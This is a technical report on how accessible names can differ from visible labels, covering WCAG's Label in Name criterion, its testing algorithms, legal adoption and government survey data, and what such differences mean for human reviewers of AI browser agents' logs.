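# Accessible names that differ from visible labels, and what this means for records of AI agents' actions

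## How a control gets its accessible name, and how that name can differ from the screen

A web page or desktop program has both a visual display and an accessibility tree, which is a structured description of the same interface. A browser or operating system builds the tree for assistive technology, such as screen readers, that helps people with disabilities use a computer. Each button, link or text field normally has an entry in the tree, and most entries have a name. This name usually matches the text on the screen, but sometimes differs because of a coding mistake, an outdated label or deceit.

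The difference now matters beyond accessibility because many AI agents, programs in which a language model operates a browser or computer for someone, read the accessibility tree and act through it. Their logs therefore often record a control's name from the tree instead of the words a person would have seen on the screen. Anyone who checks such a log to see, for example, whether the agent pressed "Delete draft" or "Delete account" relies on the accessible name matching the visible label.

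### The tree, its entries and its readers

The browser derives the accessibility tree from the document object model (DOM), its internal representation of a page's HTML. Bay's *Full accessibility tree in Chrome DevTools* shows the tree that Chrome builds for a small form asking the user's age. The number field has the role "spinButton", the name "Age" and the value 42. The two buttons below it have the role "button" and the names "Back" and "Next". Chrome marks some wrapper elements, which carry no meaning of their own, as ignored and does not pass them to assistive technology.

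An entry can hold a role, which is the kind of control, such as button, link or checkbox, and an accessible name, which is the text the browser computes to identify the control. Some entries also have a description, a longer explanation that adds to the name, and most have states, such as checked or disabled. Page authors can set or change all of these with ARIA, a family of HTML attributes. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, defines ARIA in *Accessible Rich Internet Applications (WAI-ARIA) 1.3* (2026). The browser passes the entries to the operating system's accessibility interface, such as UI Automation on Windows or AT-SPI on Linux, where other programs can read them.

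Screen readers speak a control's name and role ("OK button"). Voice-control programs such as Dragon match the user's spoken command against the names. Developers look at the same information in test tools such as Chrome's Accessibility tab, described in Chrome for Developers' *Accessibility features reference*.

AI agents have more recently begun to read the accessibility tree too. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks in which an agent could receive a screenshot, a text version of the tree, or both. The tree is attractive partly because it is brief. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes one form field that took more than 100 lines of HTML but only a couple of lines of tree text.

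A control's visible label is the text on or beside it that a sighted person takes as its label. WebAIM's *Decoding Label and Name for Accessibility*, a guide for web developers, distinguishes the label, which people see, from the name, which assistive technology gets.

### The order of the computation

A single control may have half a dozen pieces of text competing to name it. W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026), a working draft and the current version of the specification, puts them in order so that all browsers arrive at the same answer. The browser first checks whether the element's role permits a name at all (a plain container, with the role "generic", may not have one). It then goes through these steps and stops at the first that yields text:

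1. **Hidden elements.** An element that the author has hidden with `display:none`, `visibility:hidden` or `aria-hidden="true"` contributes nothing, unless a label reference points directly at it. Text that is off-screen, behind another object or fully transparent does not count as hidden here, and it can still form part of a name.
2. **`aria-labelledby`.** This attribute lists the identifiers of other elements on the page. The browser collects the text of each and joins the pieces with spaces.
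3. **Embedded controls.** A label can contain a control of its own, as when a checkbox has the label "Remind me in 10 minutes" and the 10 sits in an editable box. The box's current value becomes part of the checkbox's name.
4. **`aria-label`.** The text of this attribute becomes the name outright.
5. **Native labels.** These are HTML's own labelling features, chiefly the `label` element for form fields and the `alt` text of images.
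6. **Content.** Some roles, including button and link, can take their name from the text inside the element. The browser gathers it from every nested element and includes any text that a style sheet inserts before or after.
7. **`title`.** The browser falls back on the tooltip text if nothing else has produced a name.

Under W3C's *HTML Accessibility API Mappings 1.0* (2022), images, links and form elements all take their names from ARIA first, but the later steps vary a little. Without a name from ARIA, an image uses `alt`, then `title`. A link uses its own text, then `title`. Form elements without a special rule use the `label` element, then `title`. Text inputs can also use the grey placeholder text inside the box as a last resort, but W3C's *WAI-ARIA Authoring Practices 1.2* (2021) advises against relying on it because it disappears from view.

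Take a button with this markup:

`<button aria-label="Log in">Sign in</button>`

A button shows "Sign in" on the screen, but its `aria-label` is "Log in". The browser finds that the button is not hidden, has no `aria-labelledby`, and is not inside another control's label. At step 4 it finds the `aria-label`, returns "Log in" and stops before step 6, where it would have used the visible text. If the author deletes the `aria-label`, the browser reaches step 6 and the name becomes "Sign in". If the author moves "Log in" to a `title` attribute instead, the name is also "Sign in", and "Log in" becomes the description.

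`aria-labelledby` and `aria-label` are the two steps in computing an accessible name at which an author can replace the visible text entirely. `alt` text can do the same for words that are part of an image. An author can also remove visible words from the name by marking them `aria-hidden`, or add words to it by putting invisible text in the content. The `title` attribute supplies the name only when no other source does.

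W3C warns that putting either ARIA attribute on a button or link hides the text inside from users of assistive technology, and it advises against this except in rare circumstances. The hidden text may remain in some copies of the tree. In the internal Chrome tree that Bay prints, each button has a separate text node beneath it, so a tool that reads that tree could perhaps still find "Sign in" one line below "Log in". A log that keeps only the control's own role and name would omit the hidden text.

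### Five ways for the name to differ

If a control's visible label is "Sign in" but its accessible name has been replaced with "Log in", the two mean the same, but a Dragon user who says "Click Sign in" will get no response. Nothing in the name computation limits how much the replacement can differ from the label, so the browser would also use "Create account" as the name.

Developers can make a link's accessible name differ from its visible text by accident. In an example from WebAIM, a link reads "Apply now" and has a small PDF icon beside it. The developer adds `aria-label="PDF"` to describe the icon, assuming the browser will append this to the link text. The browser replaces the text instead, so the link's entire accessible name becomes "PDF". WebAIM reports that people often make this assumption about ARIA labels.

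A case like this, where the accessible name does not contain the visible label, is a mismatch. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) forbid it in a criterion called label in name, which W3C's *Understanding SC 2.5.3 Label in Name (Level A)* explains.

**Extra hidden text** can make a button's accessible name longer than its visible label. For example, a button with no `aria-label` might contain "Sign in" followed by "to your business account" in a span that the style sheet moves off the screen. A sighted user sees only "Sign in", but the accessible name is "Sign in to your business account". CSS-Tricks, a web-development site, lists a button with this kind of hidden span as an example of poor practice. Developers also commonly use the technique to help screen reader users, and whether it helps depends on the extra words.

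An everyday example appears on the page that Vardanyan reproduces, where an asterisk after the words "Total Weight (kg)" marks a required field. The asterisk has the `aria-label` "Required question", so the field's name in the accessibility tree is "Total Weight (kg) Required question". The asterisk is in a plain span, an element that is not supposed to have a name of its own. But the browser applies that prohibition only to the element whose name it is computing, so it includes the span's label when it collects text for the field's name.

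An accessible name can become stale, meaning that it was once right but no longer matches the screen. For example, a script may change a button's text from "Log in" to "Sign out" after the user signs in. If the developer forgot that the button also has an `aria-label`, its accessible name is still "Log in", which is the opposite action.

Only an override can become outdated in this way. When the name comes from the button's content, changing the text changes the name too. ARIA states carry a similar risk because, as W3C notes, page authors have to update most of them. W3C's *Read Me First* includes a "Mute" button with `aria-pressed="false"`. If the page's script mutes the sound and redraws the button as pressed without changing the attribute, the accessibility tree still lists it as not pressed.

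A style sheet can insert the words "Sign in" into an empty button. The words are not in the page's HTML, but step 6 requires the browser to include them in the name. The name therefore matches the screen, while someone reading only the HTML would miss the label. If "Sign in" is instead part of a background image applied through the style sheet, the computation has no text to collect.

When a button contains an ordinary image, the button's name depends on the image's `alt` text, because the browser does not read words in the picture. WebAIM gives the example of an image that shows the word "Next" and has the alternative text "Continue". Such differences are easy to create and hard to notice, because a designer can replace the picture without opening the file that holds the `alt` text.

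In the extreme case, an application draws its whole interface on an HTML canvas, a blank drawing surface. Vardanyan reports that Google Sheets, Figma and Canva work mainly this way, and that the canvas exposes none of their individual controls to accessibility interfaces. The accessibility tree may therefore have no entries for the labels a user sees on the screen.

If every step comes up empty, the control has no name and its entry is just "button". *The accessible name in HTML*, a guide from the French telecoms company Orange, gives the basic example of an empty submit button with no `title`. A "Sign in" button drawn as an image, with no `alt` text or ARIA label, also has no name. Vardanyan found unlabelled buttons even in well-known form builders and content management systems, where they open date pickers and dropdown lists. In a log, such a click shows only that the agent pressed some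 button, and a reviewer has to work out which one from its position or from what happened next.

### When the role differs

A control's role can also differ from what the screen shows. A page's author can declare a role that overrides the element's built-in one. W3C explains that this override changes the accessibility tree but not the DOM. The page can look the same as before.

Developers often style a generic container as a button and declare it to be one, as in `<div role="button">Place Order</div>`. The accessibility tree then lists a button called "Place Order". W3C calls a role a promise because declaring it does not add the keyboard behaviour that browsers give to real buttons, which the developer has to program separately. If the developer has not done so, an agent that focuses the control and presses Enter may have no effect, but its log will show a key press on a properly named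 button.

Without the declaration, the same container still looks like a button and responds to a mouse, but the accessibility tree does not list it as a button and may show its text as plain text. An agent that looks only for buttons and links can miss it, and a reviewer may then wonder why the agent ignored an obvious control.

Links drawn as buttons are probably the most familiar variant. "Sign in" at the top of a page is often a link to a login page, styled with a coloured background and rounded corners. The tree lists it as a link named "Sign in", but it looks like a button on screen. Primer, GitHub's design system, reserves buttons for actions, such as submitting a comment, and links for moving to another page. By that convention, the role in the tree is a better guide to what the click did than the link's misleading appearance.

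According to the reference site specification.website, W3C's rules also let an author declare a link to be a button, though they do not allow a multi-line text box any role except its own. A recorded role of "button" is therefore weak evidence that a click performed an action rather than just opening a page.

### Differences that help and differences that mislead

Many differences between name and screen are deliberate and useful. W3C advises authors to name a button that shows only a cross "Close", after its purpose, rather than "X". For a list of contacts where every row has an "Edit" button, it suggests names such as "Edit John Doe". It also shows how `aria-labelledby` can combine the text of a "Download" button with the details beside it to produce the name "Download PDF, 2.4 MB". On a shop page with twenty buttons labelled "Buy", names such as "Buy kettle" and "Buy toaster" let a blind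 customer tell them apart. Orange gets the same effect without ARIA by putting a picture with the alternative text "the plastic duck" inside a "Buy" button.

These names are better than the visible labels for someone reading a log. In a table of forty rows, the reader can tell which row's button was clicked from "clicked 'Edit John Doe'" but not from "clicked 'Edit'".

The helpful names either keep the visible words and add to them, or supply words where the screen has none. Supplying words takes some judgement by the page author. Western Washington University's *Ensure an element's accessible name matches the visible name* gives the example of a magnifying-glass button named "Find". A speech user who says "Click Search" gets no response, and has no visible word to consult. "Find" is one person's reading of the icon and isn't wrong, but a reviewer who sees it in a log should not expect to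 see that word on the page.

Most misleading names either replace the visible label, such as "PDF" on a control labelled "Apply now", or are out of date, such as "Log in" on a control that now reads "Sign out". CSS-Tricks notes that a name that differs from the label may also work as a hidden voice command, which a speech user can trigger by accident.

A name can contain the visible label and still be wrong. If a developer copies the kettle's button to the toaster's page and changes everything but the `aria-label`, the screen shows "Buy" beside a toaster, but the button's name is "Buy kettle". This is not a mismatch in the sense used here, because the name contains the full visible label. It would still mislead a reviewer more than "Log in" for "Sign in" would.

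### From the tree to the log

A tree entry reaches an agent's log in a few steps. A browser tool gets the accessibility tree from the browser and writes it out as a snapshot, a text copy of the tree at one moment. Each control in the snapshot has a short identifier called an element reference. The format varies from tool to tool, and Playwright MCP, Microsoft's tool for connecting agents to a browser, has its own. In the style Vardanyan uses, the example button would appear roughly as `ref=12 button "Log in"`.

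The language model reads the snapshot and replies with a structured command that gives an action and a reference. To fill in the weight field, for example, Vardanyan's agent issues a command to type text into element 39. The tool looks up the element with that number and acts on it. According to Vardanyan, these references are stable enough for short sequences of actions. But the snapshot and its references describe the page as it was when the tool made them, so even a name that was correct then can be out of date if the page changes before the tool acts.

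The developer chooses how much of this to save. If the log has only the commands, the reviewer sees a click on element 12 but no name. If it also has the snapshots, the reviewer can look up element 12 and find "Log in". The words "Sign in" will appear only if the tool also saved a screenshot or copied the text inside the button.

The log may well repeat the name. The snapshot has "Log in", and the model, which read the snapshot, may write that it will click "Log in" and later report that it clicked "Log in". All three come from the same `aria-label`, so their agreement doesn't confirm what the screen showed.

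## The WCAG rule that a control's name must contain its visible label

WCAG success criterion 2.5.3, Label in Name, applies to user interface components "with labels that include text or images of text" and requires that "the name contains the text that is presented visually". A button that shows "Search" may have the name "Search for a value", but not "Find". The criterion is at Level A, the lowest of WCAG's three levels, so a site that fails it cannot claim conformance at any level.

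The criterion was introduced in WCAG 2.1, which became an official W3C standard on 5 June 2018, according to *WCAG 2.1*, a guide from the accessibility software company Deque. The previous version, WCAG 2.0, required images to have equivalent alternative text, and WebAIM notes that one could defend "Continue" as an equivalent of "Next". Under version 2.1, "Continue" fails because the name must contain the visible word "Next", as "Next Page" does.

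The criterion helps voice-control users, who may say "Click Sign in" and get no response because the button has another name. In an example from W3C's *Technique G208*, which describes one way to meet the criterion, the button beside a search field shows "go" but has the `aria-label` "search". *Label in Name*, from Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office, describes a shop page where saying "Click Buy" does not activate a button that reads "Buy".

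The rule also helps other people. When the name and label differ, a blind user may hear a sighted colleague say "click on Next" and find no control with that name. A screen reader user with some sight may see one word and hear another. Users with cognitive disabilities have to remember a command that differs from the label on the screen.

### From "Speech Input" to "Label in Name"

The criterion began in 2016 as W3C's *Proposed Speech Input*, which would have barred content from obstructing spoken access to commands. The proposal illustrates the problem with two stories. In one, a user says "submit" several times to a button labelled "submit", gets no response, and has to steer the mouse pointer by voice. On the next visit, the user remembers that the site works badly with speech, but not which button was at fault. In the other, a user says "time" while dictating a gift note. The page has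 a link with a hidden label containing "time", so the software follows the link and the user loses the note. The same thing happens on the second attempt.

By mid-2017 the proposal had narrowed to a requirement about names. W3C's *Accessibility Guidelines Working Group Teleconference* (2017) records that the working group accepted it for the draft on 22 June, under the title "Accessible Name". Kathy Wahlbin, who presented it, explained that it covered visible text but not icons. An earlier draft had also specified where in the name the visible text should appear, but the drafters had already reduced that to a best practice. When one participant asked whether the rule could ever be a bad idea, Wahlbin said she had looked for such cases and found none. Another participant raised the problem of authors who choose a bad visible label, such as a whole sentence of instructions, and Wahlbin suggested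 including this in the explanatory document as an example of poor user experience.

The wording that Joshue O Connor (2017) circulated after the meeting applied to any "active control" with a "visible label". In September the editors replaced these phrases with terms that WCAG already defined. David MacDonald (2017) pointed out that a criterion mentioning only text might pass a page that shows a picture of the word "go" beside a field named "search". MacDonald asked for the words "or images of text", which are in the final version, and also wanted "visible label" back. Stephen Repsher (2017) of Boeing replied that a label is visible by definition, since WCAG defines it as something presented to all users, and that a label can be an icon with no text.

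The remaining changes were small. In November 2017, Andrew Kirkpatrick (2017) of Adobe recorded agreement on a grammatical rewrite of the criterion, which by then was titled "Label in Name". According to W3C's *Draft Responses to Dec WD Issues*, the group declined a request to reword the criterion but added "visually" at the end for clarity. Kirkpatrick (2018) recorded the consensus on this in January 2018.

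Where to put the criterion took more argument. In early 2018 it was numbered 2.4.12, and one plan would have moved it to guideline 4.1, which deals with compatibility with assistive technology. Kirkpatrick (2018) opposed the move in April, arguing that the criterion was about writing labels that support people who navigate by speech, not about exposing information in a form that assistive technology can recognise. It therefore belonged with the other criteria on input methods, and it ended up there. For anyone who wants to use the criterion as evidence about a log, this placement suggests that its drafters were not trying to guarantee that the accessibility tree accurately represents the screen.

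### Which words count as the label

Comparing a control's name with its label requires first deciding which text on the screen is the label. W3C advises counting only the text right next to the control. In languages written from left to right, the label for a text field or dropdown list is the text to its left, or above it if there is nothing on the left. For checkboxes and radio buttons, it is the text to the right. For buttons and tabs, it is the text inside, and for an icon that works as a button, it is the text immediately below.

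Headings, instructions and the shared title of a group of fields do not normally count as a control's label. Michael Gower of IBM gave the example of a phone number split over several fields under the group label "Work Phone". If "Work Phone" counted as the label of the first field, that field's accessible name would have to include those words, and the screen reader would have more to read out. Gower saw a real danger that liberal readings of "label" would make pages much worse for screen reader users. The narrow reading also makes the test more predictable, because two testers are more likely to pick out the same words.

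The meaning of a click often depends on the price, the product's name and the warning above the button. None of these is part of the label, so a control's name can satisfy the rule without including them, which is a drawback for a reviewer of agent logs.

Placeholder text counts as a label only if no other text is near the field. In that case, someone using speech input will probably try saying the placeholder, so W3C treats it as a candidate for the label.

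The rule applies to pictures of words as it does to words, but not to symbols, even if the symbols are letters. The "B" and "I" buttons in a text editor stand for bold and italics, an "ABC" button stands for the spelling checker, and an "x" in the corner of a window stands for closing it. WCAG defines text as expressing something in human language, which these letters don't do, so the name should give the button's function, such as "Check spelling". A ">" that imitates an arrow is also a symbol. But people read "A>B" as a mathematical statement, and W3C wants the name to keep such a formula as it is written. If an author spells out "11×3=33" in words, the user may choose different words ("times" or "multiplied by") and get no match.

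Capital letters and most punctuation don't affect whether a name matches its label, because speech users don't say them aloud. The name can also omit text in round brackets, which speech users tend to leave out. A field labelled "Date (YYYY-MM-DD)" can be named "Date", but the author must then convey the required format another way.

A control with a visible label but no accessible name fails both this criterion and the separate WCAG requirement that every control have a name.

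Authors may still add words to a label through hidden text or ARIA. In one example in *Technique G208*, a "Read more" link has the `aria-label` "Read more about Insufficient link names". The visible words should normally come first, and W3C suggests that extra context may fit better in the control's description, which leaves the name unchanged. The technique's test is whether the name contains the same letters in the same order as the visible label. Authors do not have to use the technique, because W3C's techniques are only examples of how to meet a criterion.

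### The test rule and its algorithm

It is not always clear whether a name "contains" a label. A link's name "Discover Italy" contains every letter of the visible label "Discover It", in order and without a gap, but a speech user who says "click discover it" has not said the link's name. W3C's *Visible label is part of accessible name* is an attempt to settle such cases with a repeatable test. It is rule 2ee8b8 in a collection of test rules for people and software that check pages against WCAG. In November 2026 W3C still marked it as proposed.

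The rule covers only part of the criterion. The element must have a role that takes its name from its content, such as button, link, checkbox or tab. It must have visible text, and it must have an `aria-label` or `aria-labelledby`. The last two conditions concern wording. Neither the name nor the label may contain an abbreviation, and any word that occurs in both must have the same spelling and hyphenation in each. Where those conditions fail, W3C says that the algorithm should not be used, though the criterion itself could still apply. (The draft is not quite consistent here, since one of its failing examples is a link that shows "W C A G" and has the name "WCAG".)

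For an element that qualifies, the tester takes the visible text and the accessible name and puts both through the same steps:

1. **Brackets.** Remove round brackets and everything between them. Square and curly brackets stay for now.
2. **Normalisation.** Convert the text to a form in which capitals and small letters are equal, and in which different encodings of the same character are equal too.
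3. **Symbols.** Replace every character that is not a letter or digit with a space. Do the same for letters that serve as symbols, such as an "X" for "close". W3C concedes that this often requires a judgement.
4. **Words.** Split the result into a list of words. In English the spaces are enough to go by, but Thai, Chinese and Japanese need other methods.

The tester then checks whether all the words in the label's list appear in the name's list in the same order, with no other words between them. The name's list may have other words before or after them.

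Six of W3C's examples, three that pass and three that fail, show what the steps do:

| Visible label | Accessible name | Words of the label | Words of the name | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next Page | Next Page in the list | next, page | next, page, in, the, list | Pass |
| Search by date (YYYY-MM-DD) | Search by date | search, by, date | search, by, date | Pass |
| X | anything | none | anything | Pass |
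| Discover It | Discover Italy | discover, it | discover, italy | Fail |
| Download specification | Download the specification | download, specification | download, the, specification | Fail |
| 11×3=33 | 11 times 3 equals 33 | 11, 3, 33 | 11, times, 3, equals, 33 | Fail |

The "X" button passes because its X counts as a symbol, so the list of words in its label is empty, and an empty list counts as part of any list. The button would pass with any name, including "Confirm purchase". Another WCAG criterion, on text alternatives, requires the name to suit the symbol, but this test does not check that.

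"Download the specification" fails because the extra word interrupts what the user would say, even though it wouldn't mislead anyone reading it in a log. The test is stricter here than W3C's explanation of the criterion, which lists inserted words and changed word order only as potential future failures.

The label in this test is the text a person can see, including text that the author has removed from the accessibility tree. W3C gives the example of a link that shows "Download gizmo specification" but marks "gizmo" as `aria-hidden`. Its name is "Download specification", so it fails. The rule applies to this link only because it also has an `aria-label`. It does not apply to a button without one that shows "Delete all" with "all" marked `aria-hidden`, even though the button's name is "Delete", which clearly breaks the criterion.

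The rule also excludes form fields, because the text inside a field is its value, not its label. WebAIM describes a field labelled "First Name" whose `aria-label` is "Your Name". This fails Label in Name, but a tester has to find it by other means. Testers also have to check words inside images by other means, because the algorithm does not read them.

W3C also says the algorithm assumes that the style sheet does not rearrange the words, so their order on the screen matches their order in the page's code. Another assumption is that text in brackets is dispensable. This is nearly always true in English, but often not in German, where brackets can indicate two alternative forms, or in Arabic, where they often serve as quotation marks. W3C mentions English exceptions such as the links "Dune (1984 film)" and "Dune (2021 film)", both of which step 1 reduces to "dune". A link with the visible label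 "Dune (1984 film)" and the accessible name "Dune (2021 film)" would therefore pass, and an agent's log would record the wrong film.

W3C allows for such gaps in how it interprets results. A page that fails the test does not satisfy the criterion, but a page still needs further testing if it passes or if the rule does not apply.

The algorithm is fairly new. In January 2022, ACT Rules' *Visible label is part of accessible name* required only that each piece of visible text match the name or be contained in it, ignoring symbols and differences in capitals or surrounding spaces. Read literally, that version would have passed a control with the visible label "Discover It" and the name "Discover Italy". It had three failing examples, compared with sixteen in the current version.

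### The axe-core version

Most developers who encounter the criterion do so through an automated checker. Axe-core, Deque's testing engine, has a rule called `label-content-name-mismatch`, which Deque University documents in *Elements must have their visible text as part of their accessible name*. It has the same basic scope as W3C's rule, covering elements with a suitable role, visible text, and an `aria-label` or `aria-labelledby` attribute. The name must match or contain the complete visible text, ignoring only capitalization and spaces at either end. Deque rates the impact of a failure on users as serious.

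As described, this check is closer to the 2022 test than to the current one. Its description doesn't mention whole words, which matters for opposites such as "Subscribe" and "Unsubscribe", "Lock" and "Unlock", or "Install" and "Uninstall". A plain comparison of characters would accept "Unsubscribe" as the name of a button labelled "Subscribe", because the longer word contains the shorter one. W3C's algorithm compares whole words, so it would reject that name.

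Deque labels the rule "WCAG 2.1 Experimental" but does not give a reason. The most likely reason is that a person has to look at the page to make parts of the decision. Software that reads the page's text cannot easily tell whether an "X" is a letter or a cross. Some icon fonts display the typed word "search" as a magnifying glass, so the word is in the page's code but nobody sees it. W3C passes a button with this icon and the name "Find", but a checker that relied on the code would report it.

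The experimental mark matters because Deque's browser extension has left experimental rules off by default, so a developer who runs it on a page full of mismatches can get a report with no issues. A clean result from axe is weak evidence that a site's names match its labels, unless the tester turned the experimental rules on.

Deque publishes no list of false alarms, but W3C's exclusions suggest where they may occur. Deque's description makes no exception for abbreviations, so a link that shows "St Paul's" and has the name "Saint Paul's" would count as a failure, although a speech user would say the same thing for both. The description also makes no exception for bracketed text, so "Search by date (YYYY-MM-DD)" with the name "Search by date" could raise a false alarm under W3C's guidance. The software may be more lenient than its description. W3C rates axe-core's results as consistent with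 the proposed rule, based on tests of a pre-release version with the experimental rules enabled. ACT Rules gave the same rating to axe-core and two other checkers, QualWeb and SortSite, on the 2022 examples.

### Where the law requires it

WCAG has no legal force of its own, but laws and regulations adopt it, usually at Level AA. That level includes all the Level A criteria, one of which is Label in Name.

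The 2021 version of EN 301 549, the European standard for accessible information technology, includes the Level A and AA criteria of WCAG 2.1, among them criterion 2.5.3. For some years, EU law has required public bodies to make their websites and apps accessible, and it presumes that those which meet the standard comply. The European Accessibility Act extended accessibility duties to many private businesses, including online shops and banks, from 28 June 2025, but it exempts very small companies that provide services. The Act states its requirements in general terms and does not cite criterion 2.5.3, so a shop can use the standard to show compliance but is not strictly required by law to follow it. Deque University lists both EN 301 549 and the French government's guidelines, RGAA, among the standards for its rule.

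The United States has a narrower rule with later dates. In April 2024 the Department of Justice adopted WCAG 2.1 Level AA for the websites and mobile apps of state and local governments, under Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). CTAS's *DOJ Extends WCAG 2.1 AA Compliance Deadlines for Local Governments*, a notice for Tennessee officials, states that this includes the Level A criteria. Governments serving 50,000 people or more originally had until 24 April 2026 to comply. Four days before that date, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) extended the deadline to 26 April 2027. Smaller governments and special districts, such as separate water or fire authorities, now have until 26 April 2028.

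School districts, universities and the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy had asked for more time or relief, citing costs and a shortage of skilled staff. Disability organisations opposed any delay, and one pointed out that the rule had already been considered for 14 years. The Department sided with the first group and wrote that it had overestimated what the covered bodies could manage.

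It also gave a legal reason that bears on criteria like this one. The 2024 rule incorporates the WCAG text of June 2018, which links to other web pages that W3C can change at any time. The Department of Justice believes those pages do not give public bodies fair notice of what the regulation requires. The fixed text for label in name is one sentence, and the treatment of placeholders, brackets, symbols and word order is all on pages that W3C can change.

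Title II does not cover private companies, so these dates do not apply to commercial sites where an agent might shop. An agent may find mismatches on a city's website until at least April 2027 without the city having missed a deadline under this rule.

### What containment allows

Even when a site satisfies the criterion, a button logged as "Do not delete" may have read "Delete" on the screen. The algorithm passes this name because it contains the label's only word. Most cases will be less extreme. A button that shows "Continue" could have the name "Continue without insurance", and one that shows "Accept" could have the name "Accept all cookies". These names satisfy the criterion whether or not the additional words are true.

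The test also checks only whether the name contains the visible label, so the name can include extra words. A button that shows "Delete account" fails if its name is "Delete", because "account" is missing from the name. A button that shows "Delete" passes if its name is "Delete account", even if the button deletes something else.

Under this rule, a reviewer can partly infer the visible label from a recorded name. If the site conforms to W3C's word-by-word reading of the rule and the control shows ordinary text, the label is a run of consecutive words from the name, apart from possible differences in punctuation and brackets. A name of k words has k(k+1)/2 such runs. "Do not delete" has six: "do", "not", "delete", "do not", "not delete" and the whole phrase. The reviewer can therefore rule out "Archive" and "Keep" as the visible label, but not "Delete".

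If the author also followed the best practice of putting the label first, only "do", "do not" and "do not delete" remain as candidates, and "delete" is ruled out. Because the working group made this position optional, a log reader is considerably less certain what the visible label was, although the choice makes little difference to a speech user.

The criterion does not apply to controls without visible text. A dustbin icon named "Archive" cannot fail it, because there are no visible words for the name to contain. Other WCAG criteria require the button to have a name that describes its purpose, but someone has to look at the icon or press the button to discover that "Archive" is wrong, because comparing text cannot reveal the error.

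This follows from the criterion's purpose, which is to let speech users activate a control by saying its visible label. If a user sees "Delete" and says "click delete", the software can find the button even if its name is "Do not delete". The extra words matter little to someone who reads the screen and never sees the name. But the drafters did not have in mind a person reading a log, who sees the name and not the screen.

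They did not have a dishonest author in mind either. The 2016 proposal treated hidden words as a source of accidents, as when a user said "time" and unintentionally activated a link with that word hidden in its name. The criterion only partly addresses such accidents. If the link had visible text, it could conform by including that text in its name and still keep the word "time". If it showed only an icon, the criterion would not apply. The person who writes the page controls both the label and the name, and can make a false name conform by adding the visible words to it.

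## Surveys of how often names and labels disagree

There appears to be no published figure for how often accessible names fail to contain their visible labels across the whole web. The closest direct evidence comes from government inspectors in Austria, Ireland and the United Kingdom, who check small samples of public-sector websites and apps, largely by hand. Automated surveys cover millions of pages but count other things, such as ARIA labels and buttons with no name, which are easy to mistake for mismatches.

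HTTP Archive, a project that crawls 17 million sites a month, is the most likely source of a web-wide mismatch rate. Its crawl tests home pages and secondary pages with Lighthouse, Google's tool for auditing web pages, according to *Accessibility* (2025), a chapter of its yearly Web Almanac. Lighthouse uses axe-core for its accessibility checks, and one of its audits has the same name as axe-core's mismatch rule, `label-content-name-mismatch`. HTTP Archive does not seem to have published results for that audit. The charts in its *Top 1,000* track whether buttons and links have a name at all, so a button that shows "Sign in" but has the name "Log in" would pass.

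WCAG Repair, which runs an accessibility scanning service, gives results from axe-core scans of 2.65 million sites in *Web Accessibility Statistics 2026* (2026). Its table of the fifteen most common failures has no entry for mismatches. However, its list of the rule groups it used does not include the experimental group, where Deque puts the mismatch rule, so the missing entry is not evidence that mismatches are rare.

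The definitions in datasets of accessibility faults also need checking. *AccessGuru* (2025), a paper on correcting such faults with language models, has a category called "button-label-mismatch" and links it to criterion 2.5.3, but defines it as a button label that is unclear or fails to specify the button's purpose. A button whose visible label and accessible name are both "Go" could therefore fall into this category.

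### Counts by government inspectors

EU law requires member states to monitor the websites and apps of public bodies, and the United Kingdom has kept a similar system. Inspectors do simplified checks, which are mostly automatic and cover hundreds of sites, and in-depth checks, in which they test a few dozen sites and apps by hand against the WCAG criteria. The figures for label in name come from the in-depth checks.

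In Austria, the research promotion agency FFG prepares the monitoring report for the federal government. FFG's *Report on Austria's digital accessibility 2024* (2024) gives the sample sizes, and FFG's *Development 2022 to 2024* (2024) gives the percentage of websites and apps that failed each of the most troublesome criteria. Together they yield these numbers for label in name:

| Year | Websites that failed | Apps that failed |
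|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14 of 23 (61%) | 9 of 17 (53%) |
| 2023 | 5 of 23 (22%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |
| 2024 | 8 of 23 (35%) | 4 of 15 (27%) |

Over the three years, inspectors found a failure in 27 of 69 website checks (39%) and 14 of 47 app checks (30%).

The drop after 2022 is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. FFG's website table covers the 23 criteria that at least half of the websites failed in 2022, including label in name. Criteria selected for high failure rates in one year will tend to have lower rates the next time by chance alone. The samples are also small. If the 23 websites in the 2024 sample were a random sample of Austrian public-sector sites, the true failure rate could plausibly be from 19% to 55%.

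A website normally fails a criterion if a single control on a single page fails it. FFG's inspectors looked at about 17 pages per website in 2024. Each of the eight failing websites may have had one bad link on one page, or a bad button in a header that appears on every page. The Austrian figures therefore show how likely a site is to have at least one mismatch, but they are little help in estimating how likely any particular button is to have one.

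*Ireland’s Annual Monitoring Report 2025* (2025), from the National Disability Authority, the country's monitoring body, counts individual issues rather than failing sites. It covers in-depth reviews of 22 websites and 12 apps (six apps, each on Android and iOS). Reviewers ran Deque's axe extension, then tested every criterion manually, using screen readers on a desktop browser and on both kinds of phone. They recorded 2,604 issues, of which 60, or 2.3%, fell under the label in name criterion. More than seven times as many, 454, fell under the criterion that requires every control to have a name, a role and a correct state.

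With only 60 label-in-name issues in total, a few sites can shift the result. An Post, the Irish postal service, had eight of them, while the competition regulator had three and the communications regulator one. The 2.3% share also depends on the number of faults unrelated to names. If the sites had fixed all 507 of their text contrast issues and changed nothing else, the label-in-name share would have risen to 2.9%.

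The United Kingdom publishes less detail. The Government Digital Service's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps* (2024) lists only the ten most common criteria for each type of test, and label in name is on none of the lists. In the detailed tests of 52 websites, the tenth most common criterion made up 3.2% of 2,736 issues, so label in name made up at most that share, or about 87 issues. In the tests of 21 apps, the maximum is 2.4% of 880 issues, or about 21. The Irish share of 2.3% is below both maximums.

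The Government Digital Service also ran simplified tests on 1,151 websites, but these provide almost no evidence about mismatches. Testers ran the axe extension, in which the mismatch rule has been off by default, and manually checked keyboard use, zoom, video and similar matters. None of the manual checks compared names with labels.

In the detailed tests, the inspectors often found form fields that had no name, or whose visible label was not linked to the field in the page's code. One common case is a date with separate boxes for day, month and year, where the code links the label to only one box. If an agent filled in such a date, its log might show one named field and two with no name.

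### A rough rate per control

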